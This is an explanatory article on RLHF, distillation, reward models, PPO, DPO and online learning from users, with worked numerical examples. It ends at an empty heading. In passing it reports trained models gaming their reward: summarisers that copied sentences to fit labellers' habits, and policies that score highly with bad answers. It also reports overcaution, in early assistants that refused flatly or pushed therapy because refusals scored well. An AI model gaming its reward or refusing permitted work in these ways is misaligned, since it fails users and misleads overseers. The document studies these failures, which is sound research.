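# Reinforcement learning from human feedback beyond distillation: learning online from users, and its risks

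## The basics of training by example and training by feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers of chat assistants apply it to large language models. The model writes answers, people judge them (or a second model predicts how people would judge them), and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, usually a larger or stronger one. Developers often combine the two methods. Some companies also repeatedly retrain a product on its own users' reactions, which provide information that no teacher model has. This also creates risks, because the answers users like are not always the ones that serve them.

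### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each taken in the context of the tokens before it:

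$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, so a language model is a policy if we treat each answer as an action. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) sets the problem up this way, with an article as the prompt and a summary as the answer.

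Suppose a model is given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and each word in the answer "It is Canberra" is one token. (The numbers here and below are invented.) If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, then "is" 0.8, then "Canberra" 0.25, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. Suppose the model gives the remaining 0.75 at the last step to "Sydney".

Those probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting model continues text, even where a user would want only an answer. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model given the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor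 of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Post-training covers everything developers do next to turn such a model into an assistant.

### Learning from examples

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies the answer, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of the example answer $y^\star$:

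$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\sum_t \log \pi(y^\star_t\mid x,\,y^\star_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms, the three tokens of "It is Canberra" contribute 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, for a total loss of 2.30. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then nudges the weights in the direction that lowers it. If the three probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6, the loss falls to 1.13.

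The arithmetic is the same whether the model learns from a person's demonstration or from an answer written by a teacher model. Training on a teacher model's answers is called distillation, at least in the everyday sense. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes this everyday sense (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs) from the older technical sense, in which the student matches the teacher's full set of probabilities.

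The technical sense of distillation goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which argued that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still a chance many times larger than that of being a carrot. That ratio shows how the classifier generalises, and a bare label leaves it out. In the Australian example, a teacher might give "Canberra" 0.95, "Sydney" 0.04 and "Melbourne" 0.008 after "It is". A student that copies the teacher's text gets only "Canberra", while one that matches the probabilities also learns that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne, and that both are far likelier than "purple".

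Hinton and his co-authors tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on the labels alone made 146. When they trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities as well, it made 74. They then repeated this training without any examples of the digit 3. The smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set, after they corrected one parameter that made it much too unlikely to answer "3". It had learned about threes from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

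Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the idea over to text, in machine translation, and compared the two versions. In the first, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{word}}=-\sum_t\sum_{k} q(k\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\log \pi(k\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the teacher and $k$ runs over the vocabulary. In the second, a search procedure finds one translation to which the teacher gives a high probability, and the student trains on that text with the ordinary SFT loss. One translation looks like a poor stand-in for the teacher, and for German and English it held on average just 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Yet copying text did better than matching word probabilities on English to German, and about equally well on Thai to English. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of the field,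 lists "soft" and "hard" distillation as names for the probability and text versions.

Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, as Lambert notes, normally a teacher and student that divide text into the same tokens, so it works best within a single company's family of models. Copying text requires only the text, which anyone with an account can collect.

### Learning from scores

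Both versions take the teacher's output as the target, and the SFT loss does not account for which departures from the target matter. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) objected in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that maximising the likelihood of human text does not distinguish making up a fact from choosing a different synonym. In the example, the model put half its probability on openings other than "It", such as "The capital is", and this harmless variety incurred a loss of 0.69. If it had put half its probability on "Sydney" at the last step, that error would have incurred the same loss.

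Reinforcement learning replaces the target with a score, called the reward. Give the model the same prompt and let it write four answers, which for simplicity all begin "It is". With the probabilities above, one names Canberra and three name Sydney. A judge gives the first a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.25, so the Canberra answer did better than average by 0.75 and each Sydney answer did worse by 0.25. The training program raises the log-probability of each answer's tokens in proportion to its margin over the average, or lowers it where the margin is negative. Then the model writes four new answers from its changed probabilities, and the cycle repeats. What rises over many rounds is the expected reward,

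$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

which is the average score $r$ of answers that the model itself writes to prompts from a collection $\mathcal{D}$. In the example it starts at 0.25 and reaches 0.9 once the model names Canberra nine times in ten.

This works without anyone writing the right answer, as long as someone can recognise it. But the model can learn only from the answers it happens to produce. If all four answers had named Sydney, every score would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the round. This is one reason developers usually run SFT first.

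### KL divergence

Both kinds of training move one probability distribution towards or away from another, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes $z$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\,\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

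Suppose that training has taken the model from 0.25 on Canberra and 0.75 on Sydney (call this $Q$) to 0.9 and 0.1 (call this $P$). Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.25}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.75}\approx 1.15-0.20=0.95$$

Swapping the two distributions changes the answer to about 1.19, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The first distribution supplies the weights, so an outcome that is common under the first and nearly impossible under the second makes the divergence very large, while the reverse case adds little.

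In distillation, the teacher comes first in the KL divergence and the student second. The word-level loss equals this divergence plus the teacher's own entropy (its built-in uncertainty), which training cannot change, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence. In RLHF, the model in training comes first and a frozen earlier copy, the reference model, comes second. Developers subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to limit how far the model moves from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues used such a penalty when they trained a model to write positive-sounding text, because a model trained only to raise the sentiment score would have become incoherent.

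### From backflips to assistants

The modern form of RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. Learning from human ratings was already an old idea, but reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can give. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by training a second network to predict people's judgements and do most of the scoring. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, giving feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. With 900 comparisons, in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task that is hard to write a scoring formula for. On eight standard robotics tasks, a system trained with 700 comparisons came close to matching one that had the real score, though results on Atari were more mixed.

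In that work, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of continuing as the behaviour changed, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept up endless identical rallies. They concluded that people need to keep judging the system's behaviour while it learns.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text two years later, using a version of GPT-2. 5,000 comparisons were enough to train it to continue a passage in a given style, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. The labellers liked these summaries, possibly because a copied sentence is quick to check for accuracy, which makes this an early example of a model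 fitting its labellers' habits rather than the task.

Stiennon and colleagues responded with closer supervision of the labellers, larger models and 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, while an SFT model ten times its size did so in 43%. Some of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for their summaries over the reference summaries by about five percentage points, but most of the effect remained.

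Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They trained it in three steps: SFT on demonstrations (about 13,000 prompts), training of a reward model on labellers' rankings of answers (about 33,000), and reinforcement learning against that reward model (about 31,000). Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the judgements used to train the reward model came from a team of about 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues said that the model had learned the preferences of those contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, rather than human values at large.

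### RLHF among the methods of 2026

Since then RLHF has become one stage among several. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, gives the usual order as pretraining, SFT, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program judges the model's responses by comparing the result of a calculation with the known answer or running code against its tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers skipped RLHF because a program could check the responses to every prompt in their training set, and they saw no reason to base the updates on a noisy reward model.

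Programs can also check far more attempts than people can. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week reinforcement learning run by the company Reflection that generated over 100 million attempts at tasks. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs $1 to $10 or more, so having people judge every attempt would have cost at least $100 million. He estimates that a judgement from another AI model costs less than one cent, and much of the "human" feedback in current recipes comes from models.

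Distillation, once used at the start of training, is now used at nearly every stage. *Motif 3* (2026) trained six specialist teachers by reinforcement learning and a seventh by SFT, then distilled them into a single model, partly because rewards from unrelated fields interfere with one another when one model is trained on all of them. Reflection also merged separate experts by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

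Meta's recipe in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses every method in this section. The small model was first trained to match the token probabilities of a larger one, Muse Spark. It then went through SFT, on-policy distillation, and finally reinforcement learning on a mixture of program checks, reward models and RLHF. Meta also collected answers Muse Spark wrote during its own reinforcement learning and RLHF runs, and kept those with high rewards as training data. A student trained on such answers picks up some of the effects of human feedback even if no person has judged the student's own answers.

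Lambert thinks that RLHF is still in use but now changes slowly and is outside the industry's main focus. He also reports that leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset. One of his example prompts, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, shows why. One answer speaks of the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing; the other says that people built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. Both are accurate, so a program that checked the facts would score them equally, but a person familiar with young children would prefer the second.

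## How RLHF turns preferences into changes in a model

When someone picks the plainer of two accounts of the moon landing, they judge only those two texts. Training needs a score for any answer the model might write, including answers nobody has read. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a reinforcement learning problem that lacks a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is adding a token, and together they fully determine the next state. RLHF supplies the reward with a reward model trained on people's comparisons.

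### Collecting a comparison

Suppose an SFT model is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and writes both answers described above. A labeller reads answer A, about the special rocket, and answer B, about the Apollo program, and picks A.

Labellers usually compare answers because they find it hard to score them one at a time. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on artificial tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per prompt by having labellers rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

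*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons inside conversations. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight in training, regardless of their strength.

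These judgements are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links.

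### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model in which a layer that outputs a single number replaces the layer that outputs token probabilities. To connect those numbers to people's choices, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

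$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1 (invented figures, like the others in this example), the chance that a person prefers A is $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or 73%. Elo ratings in chess use the same kind of formula on a different scale, and one point of reward is worth about 174 Elo points.

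Training looks for rewards that make the recorded choices likely. For a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model first gives A and B the same score, the loss on this pair is 0.69. Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B lower it to 0.31. If another labeller then picks B, the same scores give a loss of 1.31.

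Each labeller's choice shifts the gap between the two scores in favour of the chosen response, in proportion to the probability the reward model gave the other response. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, a vote for A widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it with a weight of 0.73. If 73 of 100 labellers choose A, these shifts cancel and the gap stays at 1.

Real pairs rarely get 100 votes. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to several labellers. The reward model therefore has to learn patterns across prompts, for example that plain words tend to win when the reader is a child. To test how well such patterns hold for new people, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of their labellers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the new labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers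 they were trained on. Labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the models could not have done much better.

The size of the gap between two answers' scores should also match how often people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Bai and colleagues found a close match in reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. The models were less accurate when both answers had high scores. Such answers are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained fewer of them.

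### Why comparisons fix only differences in reward

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% probability as scores of 2 and 1, and therefore the same loss. Doubling the second pair to 4 and 2 widens the gap and raises the probability to 88%. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ between prompts because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. An answer about tax with a reward of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about the moon with a reward of 2. Developers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that their labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

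A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winner is often just the less bad of the two. Bai and colleagues had this problem with harmful requests. They asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and choose the *more* harmful reply, which the reward model then learned to score lower. These comparisons included many replies to avoid but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and a flat refusal was enough to score well. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best reply in future.

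### The objective and its solution

Once the reward model can score answers, the policy can train on prompts that no person has labelled. Ziegler and colleagues' policies generated two million answers during training. On the style tasks, that was 400 answers for every human comparison. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their existing data and 369,000 generated by a language model.

For each prompt, training aims to maximise

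$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify moving away from the reference model. Besides keeping text coherent, the penalty preserves variety and holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. (A policy that moves too far can earn high scores for bad answers.)

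The best possible policy has an exact formula, which takes only a few lines to derive. Write out both averages for one prompt, leaving $x$ out of the notation:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

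This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ into the previous line gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

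The policy does not affect $\beta\log Z$, so $J$ is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and credits the equivalence to Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They interpret the reference model as a prior belief about what to write, and the reward as evidence that updates it. The reward's arbitrary zero point is harmless because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, which dividing by $Z$ removes.

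Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. Under $\pi^*$, the odds of A against B are $e^{(2-1)/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ they are 2.7 to 1, so the model writes A 73% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 raises the odds to about 55 to 1, so the model writes A 98% of the time.

| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL from reference | $J$ at $\beta=1$ | $J$ at $\beta=0.25$ |
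|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.500 | 0 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 73% | 1.731 | 0.111 | **1.620** | 1.703 |
| 98% | 1.982 | 0.603 | 1.379 | **1.831** |
| 100% | 2.000 | 0.693 | 1.307 | 1.827 |

At $\beta=1$ the model writes A exactly as often as people prefer it. With a weaker penalty, it writes A 98% of the time even though only 73% of people prefer it.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the reference model wrote A only 1% of the time, the solution would raise that to 2.7% at $\beta=1$ and 36% at $\beta=0.25$. An answer with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero, whatever its reward.

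In the table, going from 73% to 98% roughly doubles the gain over the starting reward of 1.5, but multiplies the KL divergence by more than five. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real training runs, where reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. They explained that for small changes in a policy, reward grows in proportion to the change and divergence grows with the square of the change. From this they inferred that most of RLHF training makes only changes small enough for this relationship to hold.

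They also set $\beta$ to 0.001. The divergence in their runs was typically below 100, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might be unnecessary. With $\beta$ this small, the exact solution would put nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, so training presumably ended well before their models reached it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen divergence.

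### How PPO approaches the solution

Nobody can calculate $\pi^*$ directly for a real model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens. Developers instead improve the policy in small steps, using samples of its answers. The standard algorithm in early RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games.

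In each round, the current policy writes a batch of answers. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts how much reward an answer will earn, given the text so far. A token's advantage is an estimate of how much the reward exceeded that prediction. If the value function predicted 1.5 for the moon prompt and the policy wrote A, which scored 2, then A's tokens would have an advantage of about 0.5 before the penalty. If the policy wrote B instead, the advantage would be about −0.5.

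The program then adjusts the tokens' probabilities as in the Canberra example, with the advantage in place of the margin over the batch average. In that example, however, the model wrote new answers after every update. PPO reuses each batch for several updates, which gets more out of each sample but creates a problem. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and repeated updates on the same batch can change it far too much. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises the average of

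$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage and "clip" means that any ratio outside the range counts as the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.25 earns nothing more for rising above 0.30 if its advantage is positive, or for falling below 0.20 if its advantage is negative. The minimum ensures that a change in the wrong direction still counts in full.

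Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 was a random policy's score and 1 was the best result on each task. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any penalty, it was −0.39, mainly because one simulated robot did far worse than random. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74.

PPO for language models often uses both clipping and a KL penalty to limit changes to the policy. Clipping compares the policy with its version at the start of the round. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an approximation to a strict limit on each update that takes little compute. The KL penalty compares the policy with a reference model that stays the same throughout. Without the penalty, the policy could still move far from the reference model over hundreds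 of small, clipped rounds.

### How DPO drops the separate reward model

PPO needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and usually a value function, and it has to generate text throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only the policy and the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got there by rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ to give the reward:

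$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

So if a policy is the best one for some reward, its own probabilities reveal that reward, apart from the term containing $Z(x)$. That term is the same for every answer to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

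$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In the moon example at $\beta=1$, a policy that writes A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time has log-ratios of 0.38 and −0.62. The gap between them is 1, the same as the gap between the rewards of 2 and 1.

For each recorded pair, training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Each update is weighted by the probability that the implied rewards assign to the wrong choice, so the weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' implied rewards, so it can also fall when both answers become less likely, as long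 as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

In a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward instead of a learned one. Since both methods have the same objective, PPO had evidently not reached the best policy in those runs. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

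DPO's inventors ran these experiments, using models with at most 6 billion parameters. PPO's performance also depends heavily on its settings, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) warns of RLHF in general, so another team might have got better results from it. The experiments do support the claim that DPO is a much simpler way to reach comparable results. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as easier to implement and more stable to train.

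Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. In the summary experiment, those pairs came from a different, though similarly trained, model. The data doesn't include people's judgments of the new answers the policy writes as it changes.

### Three meanings of "online"

Developers call training "online" when it uses fresh information, but they may mean fresh answers, fresh human judgements, or reactions from real users.

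PPO is online in the sense that each round trains on answers the current policy has just written, which reinforcement learning researchers also call on-policy training. The reward model can stay fixed during this process. If the policy starts describing the moon landing in rhyme, a fixed reward model will score the rhymes based on what it learned from older, unrhymed answers. Basic DPO is offline because it does not generate new answers during training.

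Adding fresh human judgements means showing people the new answers and retraining the reward model on their choices. Ziegler and colleagues did this throughout training, retraining their reward model 19 times after the initial fit. On Reddit summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained without fresh judgements 71% of the time. On the style tasks, fresh judgements made no clear difference, possibly because a model can learn to recognise positive writing from very few examples.

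Bai and colleagues used fresh judgements on a larger scale. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare answers from their best models, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They acknowledged that this was an unusual use of "online", because they trained a new policy each round instead of continuing with the last one. They wanted more comparisons between good answers, where the reward model was weakest. Because RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, they gave crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

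This produced 22,000 new comparisons, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. To check whether the extra data alone explained the improvement, the researchers compared two training runs with about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only answers from the original model. The other used equal parts of those answers, answers from the weekly models, and answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several samples (usually 16). Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that better answers make better training data, but it does not separate the effect of the weekly models from that of picking the best sample. The researchers also thought their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project.

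DPO can use fresh judgements too. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) is a guide to doing this, and reports that researchers had barely explored repeated rounds of DPO at the time. The practical obstacle is cost. Lambert describes a small data contract as worth around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Developers often settle for comparisons of answers from closely related models. Lambert notes that they call this data "on-policy" too, using the term more loosely than reinforcement learning researchers do.

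Feedback can come from a product's users as well as from people paid to assess a model. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, written when ChatGPT was new, rated paid feedback higher in quality and signals from consumers' ordinary use of a product higher in quantity. It also described a recommendation system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that trained on users' actions as they arrived and regularly copied the changes into the live service.

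Online learning from users means repeatedly updating a deployed model on users' reactions to its recent answers, whether the updates take minutes or months. Bai and colleagues' weekly retraining does not count, because the judges were paid crowdworkers following instructions. A company could combine all three forms by asking users to choose between two answers, retraining its reward model on their choices, and running PPO against it. A thumbs-up on a single answer provides no pair to compare, so training on it requires other methods. ChatGPT once showed Lambert two very similar answers and asked him to choose between them. He notes that companies may use such choices to train later models or only to evaluate the current ones.

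## What RLHF adds to distillation, and where the difference narrows

When a stronger model already gives good answers, copying them is simpler than collecting people's judgements and training against a reward model. Two early results suggested the extra work was worth it. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the much larger original GPT-3. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) then warned against copying. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) cites it for the finding that a student can learn a teacher's style and confidence without necessarily learning its accuracy.

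Neither result is conclusive. The original GPT-3 had no post-training, so the comparison with InstructGPT measures the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. Distillation has also improved since 2023. Thinking Machines Lab, which runs a model-training service, reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's answers to 800,000 prompts scored 69.7% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

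### Compounding error

SFT trains the student to continue the teacher's text, but in use the student continues its own. If it makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. Researchers call this compounding error.

Suppose a student picks a bad token once in every 1,000 tokens, and that one bad token ruins everything after it. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate and $T$ is the length of the answer, the expected number of bad tokens is

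$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big]\approx\frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}\quad\text{while }\epsilon T\text{ is small}$$

because each term is the probability that a mistake has happened by token $t$. An answer of 100 tokens contains about 5 bad ones on average, and an answer of 1,000 tokens contains about 368. The answer is ten times longer but has 75 times as many bad tokens. A student that recovered at once would write only one bad token in 1,000.

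This quadratic growth was the standard view until 2024, according to Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. That year, Foster and colleagues proved that SFT can avoid it if the student is capable of representing the teacher's policy exactly. The number of examples needed then has no explicit dependence on the length of the answers, and in the worst case no method that lets the student consult the teacher does better. (The calculation above held the error rate per token fixed, while the theorem limits the error of the whole answer as examples accumulate.)

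In practice, students often do better when the teacher comments on text the student wrote than when they learn from text the teacher wrote. This advantage appears even when the two have the same architecture, so it can't be due only to small students being unable to represent large teachers. Sriraman and colleagues propose that it also arises because teachers make mistakes. If a teacher's text goes wrong at 20% of tokens, a 31-token answer is free of errors only about once in 1,000 times. They prove that a student learning from such text needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with length. If the student instead learns from what the noisy teacher would write next at each point in the student's own answers, the number grows at most with the square of the length.

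They tested this by training small models to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. With a clean teacher, models learned fastest through ordinary SFT. With a teacher that erred 20% of the time and wrote nonsense after its first error, models learned nothing from SFT, even after more than a million interactions, or from standard on-policy distillation. The method that worked had the student write its most probable token at every step instead of sampling, and it reached perfect accuracy. So training on the student's own text was not enough by itself, at least with this artificial noise.

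### Bad answers and fresh answers

RLHF also trains on bad answers. In the earlier example, every answer that named Sydney lowered the probability of "Sydney". Training an SFT student on "Canberra" alone also lowers that probability, but only because raising one probability leaves less for the others. The SFT data don't show that "Sydney" was the student's most common wrong answer.

DPO trains on rejected answers without having the policy write new ones, which helps to separate the benefit of learning from bad answers from the benefit of learning from fresh ones. A Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), found a clear advantage for online methods, which do train on new answers. The researchers tested whether the offline data covered too few kinds of answer or contained poor ones, but neither explained the gap convincingly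 by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two answers was preferable, but worse at writing answers. This can happen with DPO because its loss can fall without any improvement in what the policy would write.

This fits poorly with DPO's good results in its inventors' experiments, though PPO's sensitivity to its settings may explain some of the disagreement.

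*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) later studied how much a model forgets when it learns a new task, comparing methods with and without fresh answers, and with and without penalties for bad ones. Both methods that used fresh answers preserved old skills better and changed the model less, even though one of them never lowered the probability of a wrong answer. This counts against the idea that penalizing bad answers explains why models forget less with reinforcement learning. The rewards came from checking correctness, so the result may not carry over fully to human preferences.

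### New rules and old skills

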